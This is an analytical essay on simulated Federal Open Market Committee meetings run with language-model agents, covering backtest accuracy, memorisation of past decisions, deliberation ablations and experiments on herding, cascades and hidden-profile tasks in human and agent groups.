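A backtest runs a model on past cases and compares its output with what happened. This one covers every FOMC meeting from February 2000 to June 2026. Before each meeting, the program restores the actual interest rate, last statement and members, so a mistake at one meeting does not carry over to the next. In the results below, a predicted move of less than 12.5 basis points counts as a hold.

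| Method | Average error, all 218 meetings | Direction right | Average error, 74 meetings with a change | Direction right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated meeting | 8.3 | 90.8% | 12.8 | 91.9% |
| Mechanical vote on the same opinions | 7.5 | 93.1% | 13.6 | 90.5% |
| Always predict no change | 12.6 | 66.1% | 37.0 | 0% |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 28.4% | 35.0 | 66.2% |

The Taylor rule, a standard formula that derives an interest rate from inflation and the state of the economy, does badly here. Predicting no change is a stronger baseline, because the Federal Reserve left its rate alone at 144 of the 218 meetings. At those meetings a no-change forecast is exact, while the simulation's average error works out at about 6 basis points. The simulation does better than that forecast when the rate changes. It recognised 39 of 40 rises and 29 of 34 cuts, a strong result for agents working from economic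 data and the previous decision.

The simulation was much worse at judging how large a move would be. According to Kazinnik and Sinclair, the agents raised the rate by 50 basis points in 2022 when the Federal Reserve raised it by 75. Their list of errors implies smaller steps. In September 2022, for example, the actual rate went from 2.375% to 3.125%, while the simulation reached 2.60%, a rise of 22.5 basis points. Across the four 75-point rises that year, the simulation's steps were between 22.5 and 37.5 basis points. Kazinnik and Sinclair also credit the simulation with a quarter-point cut in September 2024, when the Federal Reserve cut by half a point. The listed prediction, 5.33%, is only 4.5 basis points below the old rate and would count as a hold. At the emergency meeting of March 2020, the Federal Reserve cut by 100 basis points and the simulation by 34.5.

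### Remembering the answers

A backtest measures forecasting ability only if the outcomes are not in the model's training data. GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, so they could include about 196 of the 218 decisions. Kazinnik and Sinclair prompted the model to recall each decision without any economic data, and it gave the correct rate change for 97.2% of meetings. They also cite a San Francisco Fed study in which ChatGPT's inflation forecasts appeared competitive in backtests but were inaccurate when the outcomes were still in the future.

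They give two reasons to think that the agents were not using this memory. One is that nine of the ten largest errors occurred at meetings whose outcome the model could recall. That rules out simple copying, but memory could still have influenced the predictions. For example, if the model recalls that rates rose in June 2022 but everything in its prompt suggests a cautious step, it might well predict a rise that is too small, producing errors much like those observed.

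The other reason is that accuracy barely changed after the training cutoff. The average error was 8.2 basis points for the 196 meetings before the cutoff and 9.1 for the 22 after it. That difference could easily be due to chance, but with so few meetings after the cutoff, the true error could also have risen by around 5 basis points.

The earlier period was also harder to forecast. Over the 22 later meetings, the rate fell from 5.375% to 3.625% in six cuts and stayed the same at the other sixteen meetings. Predicting no change at each meeting would have missed by 8.0 basis points on average, slightly less than the simulation did. Over the earlier meetings, the same forecast would have missed by about 13 basis points, compared with the simulation's 8.2. So the simulation beat the no-change forecast only in the period that the model's training data could have covered.

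That leaves little evidence of real forecasting ability on the meetings where it would matter most, but it doesn't prove memorisation. Any forecast of no change looks good over a period with sixteen holds. Based on the simulation's usual errors on holds and on changes, the expected error for this mix of meetings is about 8 basis points, close to the actual 9.1. Kazinnik and Sinclair themselves listed this kind of look-ahead bias as a limitation in their March 2026 slides.

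### From matching decisions to modelling deliberation

Suppose that memory played no part. The argument from the backtest to the deliberation would then go like this:

- The simulated committee usually reaches the decision that the real one reached.
- It does so because of its discussion.
- A simulated discussion would not lead to such accurate decisions unless it worked roughly as the real one does.
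- So the simulated discussion works roughly as the real one does.

The backtest supports the first premise, at least for the direction of the decision. But the claim that the discussion is responsible fails Kazinnik and Sinclair's own tests.

The mechanical benchmark starts from the same private opinions but has no discussion. A program adds random noise to each opinion, has the chair propose the median, and lets each member accept any rate within a fixed distance of its own. It repeats this 10,000 times for each meeting and takes the median outcome. The average error is 7.5 basis points, slightly lower than with the simulated discussion. The simulated discussion does a little better when the real rate changed, and its result is within 25 basis points of the real rate more often (94.5% of meetings against 91.7%), so neither method is clearly ahead.

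When they also removed the discussion from the simulation and combined the opinions directly, the average error fell from 8.3 to 8.0. On a sample of 60 meetings, they separately removed the chair's framing, the round on the economy and the signalling before the vote. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. They conclude that deliberation in their simulation is "consensus technology rather than information technology".

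This reverses an earlier result. *Discussion of FOMC in Silico* (Holm-Hadulla, 2026), presented at a European Central Bank conference in March, summarised the findings at that point. Over 215 meetings, the simulation's average error was 9.1 basis points, 29% lower than the mechanical benchmark's. That implies an error of about 13 for the benchmark, roughly what one gets by predicting no change. By July the simulation's error had fallen only to 8.3, while the benchmark's had fallen to 7.5. The weakness of the earlier benchmark probably explains much of the benefit that discussion appeared to have in March.

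The third premise also fails. Kazinnik and Sinclair recalculated all 218 meetings under other rules, including median voting, supermajorities, unanimity and different degrees of power for the chair. The average error stayed between 8.17 and 8.67 basis points. Since committees with such different rules fit the record about equally well, we cannot use the record to tell which of them the FOMC resembles. The private opinions start close together, and the middle one is usually near the real decision, so almost any procedure that ends near the middle will forecast well.

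The backtest can't distinguish a good imitation of the real discussion from a bad one, so these results don't show that the simulated discussion is unrealistic. Even an excellent imitation could add nothing to the forecast.

### Tuned dissent

The discussion did affect how often members voted against the chair's proposal. Removing either the round on the economy or the chair's framing raised the dissent rate by about 40%. For instance, if 5% of votes were dissents with the full discussion, about 7% would be dissents without one of these parts. Kazinnik and Sinclair do not give a margin of error for this increase.

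Dissent is rare on the real FOMC. In the October 2025 version of their paper, Kazinnik and Sinclair report that fewer than 6% of ballots between 1978 and 2023 were dissents. Presidents of the regional Reserve Banks cast most of the dissents, and no member of the Board of Governors dissented between 2005 and 2022. Members hold many private conversations in the week before a meeting and typically converge on the chair's proposal well before the vote.

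The simulated committee's overall rate of dissent is not evidence of realism, because the researchers chose it. An agent dissents only when its disagreement passes a threshold, which the researchers set so that a typical simulated committee would dissent about as often as the real one, in 4% to 8% of votes. A change from this rate could still be informative, but the belief rule leads to more dissent if the program skips a round of statements, whatever the members say. Each argument pulls the listeners towards the speaker. With the numbers from the earlier example, two confident members who start 50 basis points apart are 46 apart after hearing each other once. Without that round, opinions stay further apart and more members pass the threshold.

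The effect of the chair's framing is more interesting because the chair is not supposed to name a rate at that stage. However, the published prompt for the chair's opening statement ends by asking for a preferred rate in machine-readable form. Unless the program removes that number before the other members read the statement, it could anchor their choices.

The paper is also inconsistent about who dissents. For the scenario in which Jerome Powell remains chair through 2026, the appendix text reports 51 dissents in 30 simulated meetings, most often from the doves Neel Kashkari and Christopher Waller. A table for the same scenario shows 22 dissents in 60 meetings, all from three hawks. The tables appear to come from an older version of the program. They use ten runs per scenario, while the text uses five. They also place the agent playing Warsh among the doves at 3.38%, while the text places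 it in the middle at 3.64%. Kazinnik and Sinclair attribute the older placement to how that version represented personas. If so, changing that representation was enough to move a simulated chair from the doves to the middle.

### Institutional realism

Kazinnik and Sinclair value a simulated committee for its institutional realism, not for better forecasts. It has a chair, a proposal, a vote and members with different priorities, so researchers can use it to study situations that have occurred only once or never. In George Washington University's *Faux Fed, Real Stakes*, Sinclair compares it to a flight simulator.

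In one experiment, the President demands a rate of 2.625%, 100 basis points below the current one. In the private version, the program shifts the chair's proposal towards that demand without the other members knowing. This has essentially no effect on the outcome. Even when the chair proposes exactly what the President wants, the committee ends at 3.80%, compared with 3.81% without pressure. Once the proposal has moved at least halfway, at least ten of the eleven other members vote against it, and the median of their preferred rates becomes policy.

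In the public version, all the members learn of the demand, and the outcome is 9.7 basis points lower than under private pressure, or about a tenth of the cut the President asked for. A public demand for an increase of 100 basis points raises the rate by 11.5. Kazinnik and Sinclair conclude that voting rules can stop a captured chair but not pressure that changes what the members themselves want.

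The captured chair's defeat follows almost directly from the program's settings, because agents vote against proposals far from their own view and the median replaces a proposal that fails. Kazinnik and Sinclair also say that discussion protects the committee by building the consensus it needs to resist. But in the April runs every member's private recommendation was already at least 75 basis points above 2.625%, so a proposal at that rate would probably have lost without any discussion. They report no version of the experiment that would test this.

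The effect of public pressure is harder to predict from the rules, and it also appeared with two other wordings of the campaign. But the agents may only have moved towards a number in their prompt. They responded similarly to demands in opposite directions, which fits this explanation, and Kazinnik and Sinclair describe the demand as a focal point. A suitable control, based on Hu and Qu's experiment with unattributed answers, would show the agents the same number without mentioning a President. The effect was also only 2.6 basis points when the chair's proposal was left unchanged.

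Another experiment replaces four of the committee's twelve members. In a scenario with rising unemployment and persistent inflation, the simulated committee with its actual 2026 members cuts its rate by 66 basis points by the end of the year. With four hawks from the committee's past, it raises the rate by 43 basis points, and with four past doves it cuts the rate by 124. The difference between these two outcomes is about 168 basis points. At the first meeting, the four hawks want a rate only 37 basis points higher on average than the four doves do. The rest of the gap builds up over four meetings, each starting from the simulated result of the one before.

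The composition experiment relies on a chain of simulated meetings, in which errors can accumulate from one meeting to the next. The backtest provides little support for this procedure, because it restored the true situation before every meeting. In March, Kazinnik and Sinclair also presented a test that let errors accumulate, and the errors rose sharply when policy changed course. Holm-Hadulla described accuracy in that test as much lower.

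For this reason, the claim that membership matters far more than the identity of the chair is also hard to accept. Replacing Powell with Warsh changed the rate by only about 2 basis points, but that experiment replaced one person instead of four, and the program reset the situation before every meeting, so a small difference could not build up. A fair comparison would require running both experiments over the same chain of meetings.

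The size of the initial disagreements has some historical support. The members' preferred rates in the composition experiment span 45 basis points, and Kazinnik and Sinclair cite archival estimates of 13, 31 and 100 basis points for three meetings in the 1970s. This makes the starting opinions plausible, but it doesn't test how they change over the following meetings. The simulated effect of changing the members can't be checked directly either, because nobody can rerun a real FOMC meeting with four different members.

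### One number and one set of facts

Holm-Hadulla raised two objections that help explain why discussion adds so little. The first is that the simulation reduces monetary policy to a single number. When people vote on one number and each prefers options closer to their own ideal, the median member's choice beats every alternative. The mechanical benchmark relies on this result. But central banks also decide what to say about future rates and whether to buy bonds. With more than one issue, there may be no option that beats all the others.

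Suppose three members must choose whether to raise the rate and promise a pause, hold it and warn of a rise, or hold it without comment. The first member prefers the options in that order. The second wants to hold, preferably with a warning. The third dislikes warnings and would prefer to hold without comment or, failing that, to raise the rate. Two of the three prefer raising the rate to holding with a warning, two prefer holding with a warning to holding without comment, and two prefer holding without comment to raising the rate. So whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the result, and discussion may matter a great deal.

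The real committee's July 2026 meeting was complex in this way. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026) from September, Warsh recalls that all the members agreed in July that inflation was too high and said they were ready to act, but most wanted to wait for more data. The backtest would record such a meeting only as a hold.

Holm-Hadulla also objects that the agents share the same information and differ only in their personas. Real members follow different sources and may start from different beliefs about the economy. Discussion can improve a decision when one member knows something the others don't. When everyone has the same information, discussion can still change how members interpret the evidence, but they have no new facts to share. The finding that discussion does not improve the simulated committee's forecasts may therefore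 not apply to real committees.

### Forecasts for the second half of 2026

A model cannot correctly forecast a future decision by remembering it. The July version of the paper lists forecasts for the remaining meetings of 2026, and three of those meetings have now taken place.

| Meeting | Listed forecast | Midpoint of the actual range | Error, basis points | Real decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
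| July | 3.583% | 3.625% | 4.2 | Hold, 9–3 |
| September | 3.750% | 3.875% | 12.5 | Rise, unanimous |
| October | 3.750% | 3.875% | 12.5 | Hold, 10–2 |

The July vote appears in *A Divided Fed Raises Questions About Inflation Fight* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026), the September vote in *Warsh breaks with Trump to raise rates* (Mueller, 2026), and the October vote in *Fed holds rates steady days before the midterms* (Gioino, 2026).

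The simulation was right about July, but so were all 29 analysts whose forecasts Cooper (2026) collected in *MNI Fed Preview* before the meeting. Its forecast of 3.750% for September and October is hard to score because it lies exactly halfway between two possible settings. For June, when the committee held, Kazinnik and Sinclair counted the same figure as a forecast of a rise. By that standard, it was right in September but would be wrong in October, when it would count as a forecast of a cut because the real rate had gone up.

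Kazinnik and Sinclair planned to rerun the simulation in the week before each meeting and store the result publicly, and they proposed those forecasts as the real test. The predictions listed in their paper were also made too early to count as this test. A note dates them to 10 April, and the paper is dated 12 July, before the week preceding the July meeting began. As long-range forecasts, the predictions did reasonably well, with an average error of 9.7 basis points, compared with 16.7 for assuming in April that the rate would stay where it was.

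The simulation did worse on the July meeting with newer data. The political-pressure experiment used figures from early July, when inflation had picked up, and without any pressure the simulated committee chose 3.81%. That is 18.5 basis points above the existing rate and would count as a rise, but the real committee held rates steady. The simulated committee was perhaps one meeting early, since the real committee raised rates in September.

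Some agents' recommendations also did not match the later votes of the members they played. In the April runs, the agents playing Neel Kashkari and Lisa Cook were both doves, recommending average rates of 3.52% and 3.45%. Rosenberg and Rainey report that the real Kashkari dissented in July because he wanted a rise. Cook did the same in October, according to Gioino (2026), in *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*. Both may have changed their minds as inflation rose, and personas with newer speeches might have changed with them. In late July, Cooper noted that many analysts already considered Kashkari a possible dissenter. Scoring each member's vote, as well as the committee's rate, would show whether updated personas can match such changes.

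### A group match without an individual match

The prisoner's dilemma experiment by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, in which agents matched human groups better than they matched individuals, also compared the agents with artificial players who all cooperated at random with the same probability. This comparison tested how well the agents reproduced the variety among people. On a network where some players had many more neighbours than others, the random players matched the spread of human behaviour better than the agents did. Their distance from the human distribution was 0.074, compared with 0.091 for the agents, where zero is a perfect match. As with the mechanical vote on interest rates, a procedure with no social reasoning did at least as well as the language model.

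On the regular grid, when an agent had defected in the previous round, the relationship between its neighbours' cooperation and its next move was the reverse of the one in the human data. The results were consistent across twenty repetitions of the simulation. Measuring only the total amount of cooperation would have missed this difference.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues could find this difference because the human experiment recorded every player's moves and what the player had seen before each one. A similar test is partly possible for the FOMC, since the Federal Reserve publishes members' prepared statements after five years. The simulation would need equally detailed records. In their runs for 2026, Kazinnik and Sinclair saved only each agent's final opinion, so they could not measure how the agents influenced one another during the meeting.

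## Herding and the use of private information

In laboratory studies of herding, researchers give each participant a private clue and tell everyone how reliable such clues are. The researchers can then calculate how a rational person should use the clue and compare that with what people or agents do.

### How a cascade starts

*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) uses a simple model to show how a sequence of choices turns into an information cascade, in which members rationally ignore their private information. Suppose a committee must choose between options A and B, which are initially equally likely to be right. Each member receives a private clue that points to the right option two times in three. Members vote in turn, seeing the earlier votes but not the clues behind them.

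The first member has only her clue, so she votes for the option it favours, say A. If the second member's clue also favours A, he votes for A. If it favours B, the two clues cancel out, and in this example he follows his own and votes for B. Either way, the others can work out both clues from the votes.

Now suppose both have voted for A and the third member's clue favours B. Each clue is worth odds of 2 to 1. Two clues favour A and one favours B, so the odds in favour of A are 2 × 2 ÷ 2, or 2 to 1, which is a probability of two thirds. She votes for A, as she would have done with a clue for A, so the fourth member can't infer her clue from her vote. He therefore also votes for A whatever his own clue, as does everyone after him.

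Each clue is wrong one time in three, so the first two are both wrong one time in nine. The whole committee then chooses the wrong option, even if every later clue favours the right one. If the first two votes differ, they cancel out, and the third member is in the same position as the first. Each pair of clues is four times as likely to be both right (4/9) as both wrong (1/9), so a long sequence of votes ends in a wrong cascade one time in five. Even a committee of 25 voting in turn would be right only about 80% of the time, while 25 people voting at the same moment, each on their own clue, would produce a correct majority about 96% of the time.

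These numbers depend on what the second member does when the evidence is balanced. The rule used here comes from *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025). Bikhchandani and colleagues have him toss a coin instead, which makes his vote less informative. With the coin toss, the first two votes are both wrong two times in nine, and the third member's confidence in A falls to five ninths, but she still ignores her clue.

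Arghal and colleagues also give a general condition. A member follows her own clue unless the earlier votes make the probability of one option higher than the probability that her clue is right. After two votes for A, the probability of A is 80%, and a clue that is right 67% of the time cannot outweigh it. A member known to have a clue that is right 90% of the time would still vote with it, and the others would learn something new from her vote. Cascades are fragile because they rest on the first few clues, however many people have joined, so a modest piece of new evidence can end one.

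If members could see each other's clues as well as their votes, evidence would keep accumulating and a large enough group would almost certainly settle on the right answer. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that everyone ends up agreeing whether members see the clues or only the votes, so unanimity alone does not show whether a cascade occurred. Real committees fall between these two cases because members usually give some of their reasons before they vote.

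A member may also ignore her information to protect her reputation, because she may look incompetent if she is wrong alone but looks unlucky if everyone else is wrong too. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein described this motive in 1990. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, list it among the causes of suboptimal herding, in which people follow others although their own information would serve them better. The two kinds of herding need different tests. Removing the names from the votes should weaken reputational herding, but a member who follows others because they may know more has the same reason to do so when the votes are anonymous.

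### Committees with nothing private to ignore

The agents in the Takano simulation and the Kazinnik and Sinclair simulation share all their evidence, so they have no private information to discard and cannot herd in this sense. They can still have a good reason to follow one another. If the evidence is hard to interpret and random variation leads one copy of the model to misread it, the other copies' votes are evidence of what a more careful reading would show.

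To study herding, a researcher could have agents play regional bank presidents and give each one a private survey of firms in its district, with a stated reliability. Each agent would vote both with and without seeing the earlier votes. If an agent voted against its survey only when it saw those votes, the researcher could use the stated reliability to calculate whether the switch was justified.

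In *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models*, Jain and Krishnamurthy (2025) prove that a sequence of their agents will start a cascade after a finite number of decisions. In each agent, a language model reduces a text, such as a product review, to a few values. A separate program then applies Bayes' rule to these values and the earlier decisions, and chooses an action. The cascade follows from the program's rule, so the proof provides little evidence about what a language model would do if it read the earlier decisions itself, which still has to be tested.

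### Herding in human panels

Economists have tested cascade theory on people in the laboratory and in the field. In one field experiment that Bikhchandani and colleagues describe, professionals from the Chicago Board of Trade sometimes followed others' incorrect choices even when their own clues favored a different choice.

Herding is harder to measure in real committees because outsiders do not see the members' private information. In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, Newham and Midjord (2021) used a change in voting procedure at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks panels of outside experts whether it should approve new drugs. Until 2007, panelists voted aloud, one after another, in seating order. When the chair of a 1999 panel on the painkiller Vioxx asked one doctor to vote first, the doctor replied, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." Since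 2007, all panelists have voted at once by pressing a button and announced their votes only afterward.

The data cover 10,466 votes on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. Under sequential voting, 48% of questions ended in a unanimous vote, compared with 29% under simultaneous voting. With characteristics of the question and the voter held constant, panelists were about six percentage points more likely to match the vote before theirs when voting was sequential. But the comparison is between two periods, and the later questions may have been more divisive in ways that were not controlled for.

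Newham and Midjord therefore fitted a statistical model with two types of panelist. One type uses only private information, and the other also considers earlier votes. About half the panelists (48%) belonged to the second type. The share was 55% among temporary members and 38% among regular members. A panelist of the second type casts a herd vote only when earlier votes change what he or she would otherwise have chosen. About 9% of sequential votes were herd votes.

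That is roughly one vote per question, since the average panel had about 13 members, but it can greatly increase the share of unanimous votes. When Newham and Midjord simulated panels with their estimated values and started from even odds, 25% of sequential votes were unanimous, compared with 9% of simultaneous ones. A single holdout prevents unanimity, so one herd vote is often enough to produce it. A researcher who measured herding in a simulated committee by the rate of unanimous votes could easily overestimate how many agents followed the others.

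The model assumes that panelists want to vote correctly, so it treats all herding as an attempt to learn from others. Saab also studies FDA panels in *Sequential Voting, Deliberation, and Conformity* and concludes that experts want to conform, which may override their private information. The 2007 change in procedure does not clearly separate these explanations, because hiding earlier votes stops panelists from learning from them and also stops those who fear being the only dissenter from knowing how to avoid it.

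*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, a study of an FDA panel on heart devices, found that members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority. Early speakers may still have had considerable influence, even though this result looks like the opposite of herding. If they persuaded most of those who followed, they would rarely be in the minority. The study also examined only votes that had a minority, which leaves out the unanimous votes where herding would be strongest.

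According to Newham and Midjord, simultaneous voting makes better use of the panelists' information, mainly because sequential voting occasionally leads panelists to herd on the wrong decision. But *Innovation Adoption by Committee* (Canen and Iaryczower, 2024) finds that deliberation, which also lets experts influence each other, significantly increased the accuracy of FDA panels. Both results are consistent with cascade theory, because a discussion can reveal the reasons for a view, while an early vote reveals only the conclusion.

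### Music Lab with language models

The largest test of herding among agents copies an experiment on popular music. In Music Lab, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, people visited a website where they could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. The researchers ran nine copies of the website, which they called worlds. In one world, participants saw only the songs. In the other eight, they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Popularity was more unequal in these eight worlds than in the first, and different songs became hits in different worlds.

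In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (October 2026), Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated the experiment with 13 language models. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model's training data could include their popularity, and presented them as titles and lyrics. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite genres. It chose four titles, read those lyrics and decided whether to recommend each song. The next agent saw totals that included these recommendations.

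For each model there were 17 worlds of three kinds.

- **Independent:** 1,440 agents saw the titles in random order, with no information about earlier recommendations.
- **Weak influence:** in each of eight worlds, 720 agents saw the number of recommendations beside each title, but the order was still random.
- **Strong influence:** in each of another eight worlds, 720 agents saw the same numbers, and the most recommended songs were at the top of the list.

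The design uses 12,960 agents per model and 168,480 in total. Each choice changes what later agents see, so a small early lead can grow, unlike in a study where the researcher scripts the other participants' answers.

The researchers measured how far each influence world departed from the independent one with a quantity called Kullback–Leibler divergence:

> D = Σ p(i) × log [p(i) / q(i)]

Here p(i) is song i's share of all recommendations in the influence world, q(i) is its share in the independent world, and the sum runs over the 48 songs. D is zero if the shares are identical and grows as they diverge. For example, suppose four songs each have 25% of the recommendations in the independent world. If their shares under influence are 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, D is about 0.05. If one song gets 70% and the others 10% each, D is about 0.45.

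On average, the divergence among agents was about nine times the human value under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Models without a reasoning mode diverged 2.4 times as far as reasoning models under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5, a reasoning model, came close to the human value, while Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, diverged more than eight times as far as humans. More capable models generally diverged less, with a rank correlation of −0.85 between divergence and a general capability index under strong influence. Reasoning models also tend to score higher on that index, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of general capability.

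Part of the gap between agents and people may come from the agents' independent choices. Even without seeing any totals, agents concentrated their recommendations on fewer songs than people did. D increases more when a song that becomes popular had a tiny independent share. A song that rises to 20% of recommendations adds about 0.46 to D if its independent share was 2%, but about 0.92 if it was 0.2%. A model whose independent choices are very uneven could therefore have a higher D for a similar amount of herding.

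A second measure, which avoids this problem, is whether the outcome depends on who happens to choose first. Hashemi and colleagues calculated two correlations, for which 1 is a perfect match. The first is between songs' final popularity and their popularity in the independent world, and the second is between the choices of later agents and those of the first 30.

| Population | Weak influence: match with independent world | Weak influence: match with first 30 | Strong influence: match with independent world | Strong influence: match with first 30 |
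|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

A close match with the first 30 agents does not prove herding, because all agents in a population run on one model, so early and late agents would make similar choices even if they never saw the totals. This similarity could explain much of GPT-5's result, since its final rankings stayed close to its independent ranking. It cannot explain the result for GPT-4o-mini, whose final rankings under strong influence were largely unrelated to its independent choices. Takano and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for their FOMC agents. Kazinnik and Sinclair used GPT-4o, which was less influenced by the early agents but still followed them more closely than its independent ranking.

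Human participants also corrected their early mistakes more reliably than the agents did. In 15 of the 16 human influence worlds, the second half of the downloads matched the independent ranking better than the first half did. Under weak influence, the average correlation with that ranking rose from 0.63 to 0.77. Among the agents, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero.

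Hashemi and colleagues discuss several limits of the comparison with people. Agents read lyrics, recommended songs and had to inspect exactly four, whereas people heard the music, downloaded songs and could sample as many as they liked. When the researchers let agents inspect twelve songs, average divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, so the design affects the size of the gap, although 0.75 is still well above the human value. The researchers treat the human figures as a qualitative benchmark and call for a new human experiment with matching materials.

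People strongly preferred songs near the top of the list even when the order was random, and most models did not. In the strong-influence condition, the popular songs were at the top, so some of the human herding may only have been a reluctance to scroll. The true difference in herding between agents and people could then be larger than the measured one.

Music Lab is also a market rather than a committee. Each agent acts once, without discussion, and the group never has to decide anything. There is no correct song, and the agents neglect their own taste, as produced by a model and a short persona, rather than a private fact that the group needed. Many models give too much weight to a running total, which is a reason to be careful about displaying one in a simulated vote, but the results don't show how an agent would treat a district survey that contradicts its colleagues.

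### Traders who ignored the crowd

Hansen and Lee, both economists in the Federal Reserve System, gave AI agents private signals and found that they herded less than people. They repeated an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals in London. Participants trade an asset that will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each has a private signal, white or blue, that is right 70% of the time. They see all earlier trades and the current price, and state whether they would buy, sell or do nothing with each possible signal. A computer then picks one participant to trade and adjusts the price.

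In the first version of the experiment, everyone knows that all the traders have clues. The price then fully reflects earlier trades, and a trader does best by following her own clue. In the second version, the program that sets the price has no information about whether any traders have clues. It treats most trades as probably random and adjusts the price too slowly. Traders with clues know that most trades are not random, so after several purchases the asset can be worth buying even for a trader whose own clue suggests a low value.

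The second version therefore tests whether participants herd when herding is profitable. The table shows the share of each type of decision, from a June 2026 update by Hansen and Lee. The agent results are averages across four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

| Decision | Professionals | Agents | Agents told when herding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed own clue | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
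| Followed one clue, did nothing on the other | 20.1% | 2.6% | 21.9% |
| Herded when it paid | 4.1% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Herded when it did not pay | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Other | 22.8% | 0% | 12.0% |
| *Decisions where herding would have paid* | *39.5%* | *36.6%* | *81.5%* |

The agents never herded, although herding would have been profitable in more than a third of their decisions. The professionals herded in only about one in ten of the cases where it would have been profitable, so people also rely on their own information more than is optimal in theory. But the professionals' behaviour was much more varied than the agents'. In nearly a quarter of their decisions, they did something other than follow a clue or herd, such as refusing to trade regardless of the clue.

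The agents' explanations show that they did not herd because most of them left the earlier trades out of their calculations. In one round, earlier traders had bought four times and sold once, and the price was 62. Using only its clue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that the asset was worth 70 if the clue was good and 30 if it was bad, so it chose to buy with a good clue and sell with a bad one. With the earlier trades included, the asset was worth 96 with a good clue and 83 with a bad one, so buying was right in both cases. Across all four models, the agents considered the trading history in only about one explanation in ten.

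Instructions had a large effect on herding. When Hansen and Lee told the agents when herding was optimal, the agents herded in more than half of those situations. The agents followed their clues 98.5% of the time when green meant good news and red meant bad. With the colours swapped, this fell to 50.8%, and the agents traded against both clues in a quarter of decisions. The odds were the same in both versions, so the near-perfect behaviour in the main experiment depended partly on the colours of the clues.

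In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), agents traded in a market where people usually produce bubbles and crashes, but the agents mostly kept prices near the asset's real value. Hansen and Lee note that traders in this type of experiment know the expected dividends and can calculate the value themselves. The result is therefore further evidence that agents can be steadier than people when the answer can be calculated, but it does not test how they use private information.

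Agents also resisted a shared error in Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues' *Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (2026). Six hundred people in groups of four estimated a room's temperature over 25 rounds, using a thermometer that they knew might be unreliable, although it was always right. They also saw each other's estimates, which the researchers sometimes distorted. In some groups each reader saw a different distortion, while in others the program changed an estimate before storing it, so several readers could see the same wrong number. Groups with these shared distortions spent more rounds clustered around a wrong value. GPT agents doing the same task reported lower confidence when the estimates they saw were distorted, but did not tend to settle on the shared error as people did.

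Many agents in both the song and trading experiments may have relied on the most convenient number in the prompt, which could explain why the results seem to contradict each other. An agent choosing among 48 song titles has little to go on, and the number beside each title is an easy way to rank them. In the trading task, the prompt contains a clue with a stated accuracy, and multiplying 100 by 0.7 immediately gives a usable answer. This explanation is only a hypothesis, because the two studies shared no models or tasks. If it is right, an agent's tendency to herd will depend heavily on how the researcher presents the votes and the private evidence, and a result from one layout may not hold for another.

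### Facts that stay private

A committee can also lose private information without herding, if the members who hold it never mention it. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. In these tasks, the facts that every member knows favour the wrong option. Each member also knows something the others do not, and the group can see which option is best only by combining these separate facts. Stasser and Titus found that discussion often failed to bring them together. A 2012 review of such experiments, summarised in *Consilience* (2026), found that groups talk much more about shared facts than about those only one member knows, and are much less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all have the full information.

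*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a collection of 65 such tasks for language models. In one of them, four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. All four know that West City is across a bridge and well supplied, that East Town is through a tunnel and has shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. North Hill therefore looks like the worst choice. But one agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a fire is blocking the truck. Each fact seems minor alone, but together they rule out the bridge and the tunnel, leaving North Hill, which can still be reached by its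 driveway.

Li and colleagues gave three tasks of this kind to both human groups and groups of GPT-4.1 agents. The table shows how often members chose correctly.

| Condition | People | GPT-4.1 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Separate facts, before discussion | 12.5% | 0.8% |
| Separate facts, after discussion | 38.5% | 23.3% |
| All facts from the start, no discussion | 60.4% | 73.3% |

Discussion helped both people and agents, but neither came close to how well they could do with all the facts. People closed a little more than half of the gap between the first and last rows, and the agents closed less than a third. The agents therefore had the same weakness as people to a greater degree, even though they did better than people with full information.

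Over all 65 tasks, groups from 15 models averaged 30.1% accuracy after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 67.1%, while GPT-5 nano gained nothing from discussion. Models that did well with all the facts did not reliably do well in groups. The benchmark does not show how people would do on most of these tasks, because GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of them. Li and colleagues kept only tasks that GPT-4.1 agents usually solved with all the facts and usually failed with only their own share, so the tasks may also suit some models better than others.

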